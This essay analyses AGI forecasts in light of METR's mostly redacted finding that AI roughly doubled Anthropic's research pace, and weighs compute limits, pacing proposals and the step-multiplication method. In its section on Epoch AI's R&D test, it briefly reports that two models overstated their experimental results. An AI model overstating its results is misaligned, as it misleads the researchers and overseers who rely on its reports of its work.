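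The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

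Readers can see the benchmark scores, including those of some unreleased models, but much less of the evidence about causes. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

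The hidden part includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did report that it found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can examine whether Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but they largely have to trust METR's explanation of the cause.

Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a total above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic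 risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She is now at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

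Her argument starts from the fact that AI progress comes partly from larger training runs, whose growth hasn't sped up. Suppose larger training runs supplied a third of the earlier progress and better algorithms supplied two thirds. For total progress to be twice as fast, algorithms have to improve (2 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3), or 2.5, times as fast as before. If each supplied half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast.

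Better algorithms in turn need experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, research input grows only with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the pace at double takes more and more labour. Her rough guess is that doubling the pace today would take ten times the labour. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help a company much more than hiring ten times as many people.

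Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak support. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, which METR (2026) later followed up, developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had sped them up. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

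Cotra's answer also depends heavily on her starting number. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 2 times before the adjustment for harder ideas. AI would then be a very useful assistant, and the case for a strong feedback loop would be much weaker.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's estimate into a 1.7x speed-up in AI progress caused by AI itself. Taking 80 percent of the increase from 1x to 1.9x gives 1.7x, and 80 percent of the increase to 2x gives 1.8x. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7x estimate was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

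The group then tried several ways of estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
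| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Davidson, assuming the loop is strong enough to accelerate | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Because of these results, especially METR's report, the group forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

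The agreement in the table is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's account of its own work. If Anthropic's benchmark scores overstate real progress and its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, nearly all the dates are too early. Davidson's model also assumes that the loop accelerates, so it can't be evidence for that acceleration.

The February date shows how much the revision depends on research taste. In the median run that matches the 1.7x speed-up, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Improving by three standard deviations from there takes one year at the 2025 pace, or about six months at double that pace. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because most runs that reach 1.7x by November are already growing faster than that.

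A forecaster who says 85 percent before 2040 could get much of that probability from the revision. If she accepts 50 percent for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 and treats it as AGI, she needs a hazard of 9.5 percent a year from 2028 to reach 85 percent by the end of 2039. If she accepts 35 percent before 2028, she needs 11.5 percent a year. With a constant hazard from the start of 2027, she would need 13.6 percent. But if no such AI exists by the start of 2028, something in the November reasoning is probably wrong, and she may no longer be justified in using even the lower rates.

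### A lasting acceleration or a single jump

The simplest explanation of the surprise is that AI progress sped up. A forecaster still needs to know whether Anthropic made a one-time gain or is now progressing faster. If AGI is four years away at the old pace, a one-time gain of six months leaves three and a half years, while a lasting doubling of the pace leaves two.

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, could account for a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd warned that the model was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump. Such an increase would be hard to repeat. METR's access to internal data makes that explanation less likely, but outsiders cannot check the compute figures.

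Unreleased models are the best evidence for a lasting speedup. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to believe and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. There are too few models to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from faster progress.

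AI also isn't the only possible cause of faster progress. In April, before METR's assessment, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for everyone for a few years, even if AI does none of the research. This fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. Because other causes are possible, the 80 percent attribution matters a lot, and the evidence for it is mostly secret.

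### What the model may have left out

The AI Futures Model might instead have failed because it leaves out something important. The group looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion and called its analysis highly preliminary. Its December 2025 decision to expect less speed-up before full coding automation now looks like a mistake, though the group may have had good reasons at the time.

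Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate is a sensible way to update a model that is basically right, but it works less well if the surprise came from something the model leaves out. Suppose that before November a forecaster was 90 percent sure of the model, and put the chance of such a large speed-up at 4 percent if the model was right and 30 percent if it was missing something. After seeing the speed-up, she should be only about 55 percent sure of the model. The February 2027 date then describes little more than half of her forecast, and the rest should be spread over a much wider range of dates. Whatever the model is missing could make the date earlier or later.

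Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines which part of the loop was stronger than expected. He finds the clearest evidence for the claim that better models supply more research labour. He is less sure how far that labour can go without more computing power. Some economists had expected a shortage of computing power to cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, and a doubled pace counts strongly against that view. The doubling doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter somewhat later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He also thinks some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so progress could slow without ever larger training runs.

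He concludes that full automation of AI research is clearly closer than he had thought, but that progress is only moderately more likely to accelerate afterwards. He is less confident of that acceleration than the AI Futures Project and says it "could go either way". Even if the feedback loop fades, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

A different omission could delay the later milestones. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits research taste into two skills. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one. Companies can test this repeatedly, so they can train AI to do it. The second is knowing whether a better score reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, ronbodkin's model gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027. If the second improves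 by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029. That slower rate is a guess, but the distinction between the skills is plausible because AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer.

### Problems with the measurement

The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. Attributing 80 percent of that last increase to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.3x. This is at the top of what Greenblatt had expected for the year and would have justified a far smaller revision.

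Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests two explanations for the gap between the estimates. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own series the better guide. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right shouldn't treat 2x as settled.

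AI ability also has no natural unit. A gain of ten points on the index might take twice as much research at one level as at another, and the index wasn't designed to measure how well AI does research. Most of its benchmarks are made up of well-specified tasks. If companies have recently become better at training AI for such tasks, the index will rise faster even if progress on less well-specified work hasn't sped up.

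### Evidence from other companies

Google DeepMind reached almost the opposite conclusion about itself. AI wrote most of its production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

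A few weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed quickly, or AI may have helped with particular models without moving the overall trend. The October report should count for more because it contained measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement. But both are a company's account of itself, and neither is much evidence about Anthropic.

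Automation at OpenAI is still uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so the company finds it valuable. The 25 percent figure suggests that people still do much of the work. Even so, agents with that success rate could speed up research a lot, because a researcher can try the agent first and take over when it fails.

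Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to dispute forecasts of imminent runaway progress. By Naam's comparison, the time horizon at 80 percent success is only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Critics replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead. The second reply is hard to test because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace.

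Inventing new methods is the part of research that matters most for the later stages of the loop, and Epoch AI tested it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are hard to interpret.

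This is some evidence against the February 2027 forecast, which depends on AI having had, in September, the research taste of a median researcher. A median researcher might fail the test too, since the human method was a successful invention by specialists. But a good researcher would at least recognise the failure, and misleading write-ups are a serious problem for a system that is supposed to build on its own results. Anthropic's internal models may be much better, and one test of public models can't rule that out.

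### Whether automated coding leads to runaway progress

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In July, METR (2026) showed that the eightfold increase fits two different situations. Coding might have become at least 23 times as fast while code was worth little without other work, such as deciding what to test. Researchers would then have shifted time to that other work, so output rose only eightfold. Or coding might have sped up much less while additional code remained very valuable, so researchers chose to write a lot more of it. Further improvements in coding would add little in the first situation, because other work is already the bottleneck,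 but would still add a lot in the second.

The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made a similar argument in July 2026. He argued that coding may not be what limits AI research, because researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice important conceptual problems and invent new kinds of system. Ord doesn't think current AI has shown that it can do these things. How much AI can speed up research depends largely on whether progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which AI may be able to make, or from rare ideas such as building AI from artificial neural networks.

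METR's report, which came four months after Ord spoke, weakens the claim that coding help can't speed up progress much. If METR is right, AI already contributes a great deal without having shown that kind of originality. Epoch AI's test supports the other half of the argument, since the models did badly when they had to come up with a new method. Many small improvements could produce a 2x speed-up without producing runaway progress.

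Ord also doubts that replacing every human research skill would guarantee an explosion. Progress might still level off because each advance is harder than the last, or because algorithms approach a fundamental limit. This is the case where b outweighs a × s in the equation. Ord still considers an explosion credible and worth preparing for, and thinks even a temporary speed-up could be dangerous.

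These doubts matter to different degrees for a forecast of AGI before 2040. The slow improvement in ronbodkin's harder research skill delays AGI by 20 months, to a date still almost eleven years before 2040. If researchers need several rare ideas that AI can't supply, the delay could be decades, and a doubling of the pace in 2026 provides little evidence about whether they will need them.

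## What could delay arrival past 2040

An 85 percent forecast for AGI by 2040 leaves a 15 percent chance for all the ways it could arrive later. Growth in chips, power and money could slow, or AI could lack an ability that requires new ideas to develop. Governments could also stop development, and a war or an economic collapse could interrupt it. If the forecaster treats these four risks as independent and equally likely to delay arrival past 2040, she can give each only about 4 percent, since 0.96^4 is about 0.85.

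That 4 percent is much smaller than the chance that the delay happens at all. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2031, a three-year interruption moves it to 2034 and the forecast still comes true. But a four-year delay and a six-year delay, either of which alone would leave arrival before 2040, would together move it to 2041.

The table shows the effect of a delay that starts now and shifts the whole forecast back. It covers a constant hazard of 13.6 percent a year and a hazard that falls from 25 to 8 percent a year after 2030.

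| Length of delay | Chance before 2040, constant hazard | Chance before 2040, front-loaded hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| 1 year | 83% | 84% |
| 2 years | 80% | 82% |
| 5 years | 69% | 77% |
| 10 years | 35% | 58% |

### Slower growth in chips, power and money

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd argues that the inputs to AI progress can't keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. TSMC makes the world's leading AI chips, and AI already takes up about half of its most advanced capacity. One more doubling would use up the rest, and growth would then depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML produces. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20 percent more chips a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30 percent a year, the computing power available for AI would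 grow by about 50 percent a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

Electricity and money are less rigid limits. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take at least 40 percent. Companies could pay two or three times as much for power, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI, but power plants take years to build. Another hundredfold increase in the largest training runs would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could afford only if AI revenue keeps growing very fast. The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the whole field can't keep growing at that rate for long.

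Todd concludes that either AI will earn enough money and do enough research to get past these limits, or progress will slow. He expects it to become clear which is happening between 2028 and 2032. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by then, the yearly chance of its arrival falls substantially.

Slower growth in computing power can greatly reduce an 85 percent forecast. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, measured in doublings per year. Going from threefold growth a year to 50 percent growth a year cuts that rate by 63 percent. A forecaster who starts with a hazard of 13.6 percent a year and applies that cut from 2030 gets a 62 percent chance of arrival before 2040. To get back to 85 percent, she needs a hazard of about 25 percent a year through 2029 and 10 percent a year afterwards. That gives AGI a 57 percent chance of arriving by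 the end of 2029, so she can't defend her 2040 forecast as cautious on the grounds that it leaves plenty of time.

The slowdown in the growth of computing power has partly begun. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because developers have lengthened training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs can't keep getting longer much past 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Without the longer runs, growth would have been about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

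Plans for the next year or so still imply rapid growth. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that this implies roughly 2.5-fold growth a year, down from threefold. Forecasters who expect AGI soon also allow for a slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, before counting any help from AI.

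One reply to Todd is that ten more years of better chips and algorithms after 2029 would probably be enough to reach AGI by 2040 despite the slowdown. Todd thinks that if growth in computing power and research staff both slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress would take five to seven. At that rate, the ten years from 2030 to 2039 would contain three or four years of progress at today's pace. Adding the three years before the slowdown gives six or seven. So the reply works if AGI is less than about six years away at today's pace. On measured trends in coding, an Automated Coder is well under six years away, but no comparable measurement exists for work that depends on judgment.

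Assuming no major pause, Todd gives rough probabilities of 40 percent for transformative AI in the next few years, 30 percent for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else. If the first period ends in 2029, the chance of arrival in each year from 2030 to 2035, given that it hasn't already happened, is about 11 percent. The probability of arrival before 2040 is then 81 percent if that annual chance stays the same after 2035, and 76 percent if it falls to 5 percent. To reach 85 percent, the annual chance would have to rise to 16 percent after 2035, but Todd expects it to fall. He also says his figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so an 85 percent forecast is within his range but above its centre.

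### An ability that needs a new idea

AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones, perhaps because it can't keep learning on the job. If more computing power doesn't fix this, the arrival date depends on when somebody finds an idea that does. 80,000 Hours points out that smaller advances, such as training models to reason, have come every year or two, while fundamental ones like deep learning have come roughly once a decade.

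Suppose AGI needs one more fundamental advance, such advances arrive at random once every ten years on average, and developers need three years to turn one into AGI. The advance then has to come within the next ten years for AGI to arrive by 2040, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. If AGI needs two advances, the probability is only 26 percent. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that exactly one is missing loses 0.3 × 0.37, or 11 percentage points, which is most of her 15. The rate could be higher than once a decade, because the field is much larger than it used to be and AI can now help with the search, or lower, because not every fundamental advance would be the one AGI needs.

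A missing ability would also make the money run out sooner. In the pessimistic case Todd describes, AI automates all the computer work whose results are easy to check, and then revenue stops growing. Free models catch up with the leading ones, profits shrink, and investors stop paying for larger training runs. The causes of delay are therefore not independent, so a forecaster who adds up their probabilities will count some futures twice.

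### A law or an agreed pause

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down, which they said the world doesn't yet have.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals at the end of November, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

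In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A four-month delay would lower an 85 percent forecast of arrival by 2040 by less than one percentage point.

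A slowdown lasting many years could move AGI past 2040. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take a slowdown that long, which would probably require a deal with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. But Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

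A panel from the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, gave a 19 percent chance to a deliberate delay of a year or more in the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, December 2026). Oscar calculates that including this forecast makes the AI Futures Project's median seven to nine months later.

How much the 19 percent chance of a delay should lower a forecaster's probability for 2040 depends on the length of the delay. With the constant hazard, it lowers her probability by half a percentage point if the delay is one year, 3 points if it is five years, and 9 points if it is ten. The longest delay the panel considered was two years, so she has to judge the chance of a much longer one herself.

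Oscar's adjustment assumes that a deliberate delay is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. This assumption matters more for the probability of arrival by 2040 than for the median arrival date. If progress is slow, governments have more time to reach an agreement, and a shorter delay would push arrival past 2040. But slow progress also gives governments less reason to act.

### War and economic collapse

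A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of leading AI chips. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Todd expects that research would continue on existing chips and that new US factories could restore some of the supply within a couple of years. A war might even increase spending on AI if governments came to see AI development as a military race.

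If an invasion of Taiwan caused a five-year delay, which is longer than Todd suggests, a 25 percent chance of invasion would lower the constant-hazard forecast by 4 percentage points and the front-loaded forecast by 2. A possible invasion in the 2030s would add to these reductions, though chip production may be less concentrated in Taiwan by then.

A financial crash could slow AI progress more now than past crises did. Patent applications, the number of researchers and the size of AI models all kept growing through those crises, but a training run was then a small expense for a large company. The next generation of data centres depends on investors who expect AI revenue to keep multiplying. A crash that began with disappointing AI revenue would be especially damaging, because it would remove both the money and the reason to invest it.

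### Why the late tail matters more than the median

The August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues show that two people can both expect AI to automate coding soon and still disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. The forecasts do not account for laws or agreed pauses.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median date | 90% chance by | Rough chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
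| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 95% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 83% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 75% |

The last column is an estimate. For Halstead and Lifland, it assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve that matches their median and 90 percent dates. A straight line between Lifland's two dates would give only 60 percent. For Kokotajlo, the bell curve gives more than 99 percent, but in December 2025 he still gave a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050, so 95 percent is probably closer to his view.

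Lifland's median is ten years before the deadline, yet he gives a 75 percent chance of an Automated Coder before 2040, well short of 85 percent. If he adopted Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 but kept his own 90 percent date of 2070, that chance would rise only to 80 percent. Someone who was 90 percent sure of arrival by the end of 2039 would have a higher figure, even with a median as late as 2035.

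A forecaster's median can also move a lot while the probability of arrival before 2040 changes little. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter, and by August it was November 2027. He already thought arrival before 2040 very likely, so the two-year shift could add only a few percentage points to that probability.

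### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also list everything that has to go right. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split arrival into ten steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the ten estimates together. The last column of the table illustrates what someone more optimistic might choose.

| Step | Their estimate | More favourable |
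|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 95% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 90% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 90% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% | 75% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 85% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent arrival by 2043 | 70% | 80% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 95% |
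| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 97% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 32% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" gives such a low estimate partly because it defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The paper describes expensive or uneven AGI as much more likely by 2043, and it gives transformative AGI a 41 percent chance by 2100. The technical steps lower the 2043 estimate more than outside delays such as regulation and war do. Without any risk of outside delays, the estimate would still be only 1.1 percent.

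Multiplying the more favourable numbers gives 32 percent, even though most of them are 90 percent or higher. If the forecast covers only cognitive work, the robots step drops out and the result rises to 43 percent. To reach 85 percent with all ten steps, the steps would have to average 98.4 percent each. Either a forecast of 85 percent is far too confident, or multiplying the steps is flawed.

### Objections to the multiplication

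Critics said that the steps are correlated, since the same progress that produces better algorithms also makes AI cheaper and attracts money for chips. Correlation can make the chance that all the steps succeed much higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success if progress is fast and 10 percent if it is slow. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives about 3 percent. The actual chance that all five succeed is about 30 percent, because once the first has succeeded, progress is probably fast and the others are likely to follow.

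Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their 46 percent for chips and power, for example, is much higher than they would give without that assumption. This works in principle, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however strongly the steps are related. But it is hard to estimate probabilities for a very different world without slipping back into estimates that fit the present one. Much of their war estimate, for instance, rests on the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips. If chip production had already grown massively, as the earlier step requires, that dependence would probably be weaker. Sanders accepted that their estimate might be too pessimistic for this reason.

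Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to estimating the chance of AGI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. If some steps aren't necessary, the product can be the correct chance that all of them happen and still be far below the chance of AGI. He compared it to adding up five random numbers. The total is above average half the time, but all five numbers are above average only 1 time in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and very capable AI could make up for mediocre robots.

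They replied that they had kept the steps general and considered a wide range of computing requirements, so the possibility of algorithms that need little computing power already raises their estimate for chips. That covers one trade-off but not the one Christiano thought most important, which is that automating research would radically speed up everything else. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did expect AI to speed up research, but by much less. Sanders agreed that their biggest disagreement with Christiano was probably over the rate of AI self-improvement.

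Another critic noticed that the list includes five events that could derail AGI but none that could make it more likely. He suggested an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. If each has a 5 percent chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it rises to about 3 percent. Sanders said that including such events was very reasonable and that the forecast did not explicitly include them. This omission is a serious problem for the headline figure, because even small chances of another route to AGI can add up to more than the original estimate.

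Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. Part of his complaint is that people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 percent, even when the earlier steps, if they happened, would make it almost certain. These small underestimates compound. If ten steps each deserve 97 percent, the chance of all ten is 74 percent, but giving each step 90 percent lowers the result to 35 percent.

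Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that almost any list of ten steps will give low odds. They answered that the future really is uncertain, and invited readers to put in their own numbers. A commenter who defended the method pointed out that businesses use it successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But those businesses can measure how many people pass each stage, and nobody has such data for AGI.

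Forecasters can just as easily overestimate the chance of early arrival by treating overlapping routes to AGI as independent. Ten independent routes with a 20 percent chance each give an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Someone defending 85 percent before 2040 should check that she hasn't counted several versions of the same route separately.

### What has happened to the steps since 2023

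The evidence has changed most for the first three steps. 80,000 Hours reports that an OpenAI model had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems by September 2026. By then, training on problems with checkable answers had also produced very fast gains. These results make the 60 percent estimate for the algorithms look low, though it's still unclear whether the same methods will work for nearly every job.

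The learning estimate of 40 percent rested largely on the worry that AI would have to learn many tasks from slow, expensive experience in the real world, as self-driving cars do. That worry has proved mostly wrong for mathematics and programming, but it is still reasonable for work whose results take months to appear. Todd lists it among the ways progress could disappoint.

The 16 percent estimate for cost was the lowest of the ten probabilities and now looks the weakest. It relied on comparing AI with a very high estimate of the computation in a human brain. Even in 2023, critics noted that GPT-4 could write text for far less than a person would charge, and more efficient algorithms have kept lowering the cost since then. Raising this estimate alone to 90 percent increases the total from 0.4 to 2.2 percent, so correcting any single estimate would still leave the forecast low.

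Chip production and data centres have grown quickly, which makes the fifth step more likely, although Todd's limits would start to matter around 2030. Progress in robotics has changed the outlook least. Todd says robotics is advancing rapidly but still lags behind, and that robots will take longer to deploy. This lag hardly matters for forecasts of AGI defined by cognitive work, but it could delay transformative AI by years.

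Faster technical progress also weakens the case for the last five estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, so a war or depression that delayed it by a few years could easily push it past the deadline. They accepted that such events would be much less likely to matter if AGI could come early. Regulation is the exception, because faster progress has led AI companies' employees and one of their chief executives to ask for ways to slow down. If governments respond only with waiting periods of a few months, the 70 percent estimate is too pessimistic, but a decade-long international pause would by itself make an 85 percent forecast wrong.

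## Other people's forecasts and their record

A forecaster who gives AGI an 85 percent chance of arriving before 2040 is more confident than most of the groups that have published forecasts. Some members of those groups know things she doesn't, so their forecasts are evidence. How far she should move her estimate towards theirs depends on what question they answered and how well their earlier forecasts turned out.

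### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", meaning when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it. The 1,714 people who answered gave it, on average, a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

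Another 774 answers concerned the date when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. These gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116. The 50 percent date is 69 years later than the one for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

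Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may be a cause. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all occupations. That would draw their attention to the hardest cases. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

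The probability for 2040 depends heavily on whether respondents are asked about AI doing all tasks or all occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the date for a 25 percent chance of AI doing all tasks in the early 2030s. Drawing a straight line from there to 50 percent in 2047 gives a chance of nearly 40 percent before 2040. For all occupations, the chance is little more than 10 percent. The median respondent also gave only a 10 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, which is hard to reconcile with a 50 percent chance of AI doing every task by 2047.

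Even the format of a question changes the answer. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arrival. The others gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about all tasks, the 50 percent date was 2040 (17 years away) with the first format and 2057 (34 years away) with the second. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two. Someone who estimates the chance of AGI before 2040 is using the second format. She can check her estimate by also naming the year in which she would reach 85 percent and seeing whether the two answers agree.

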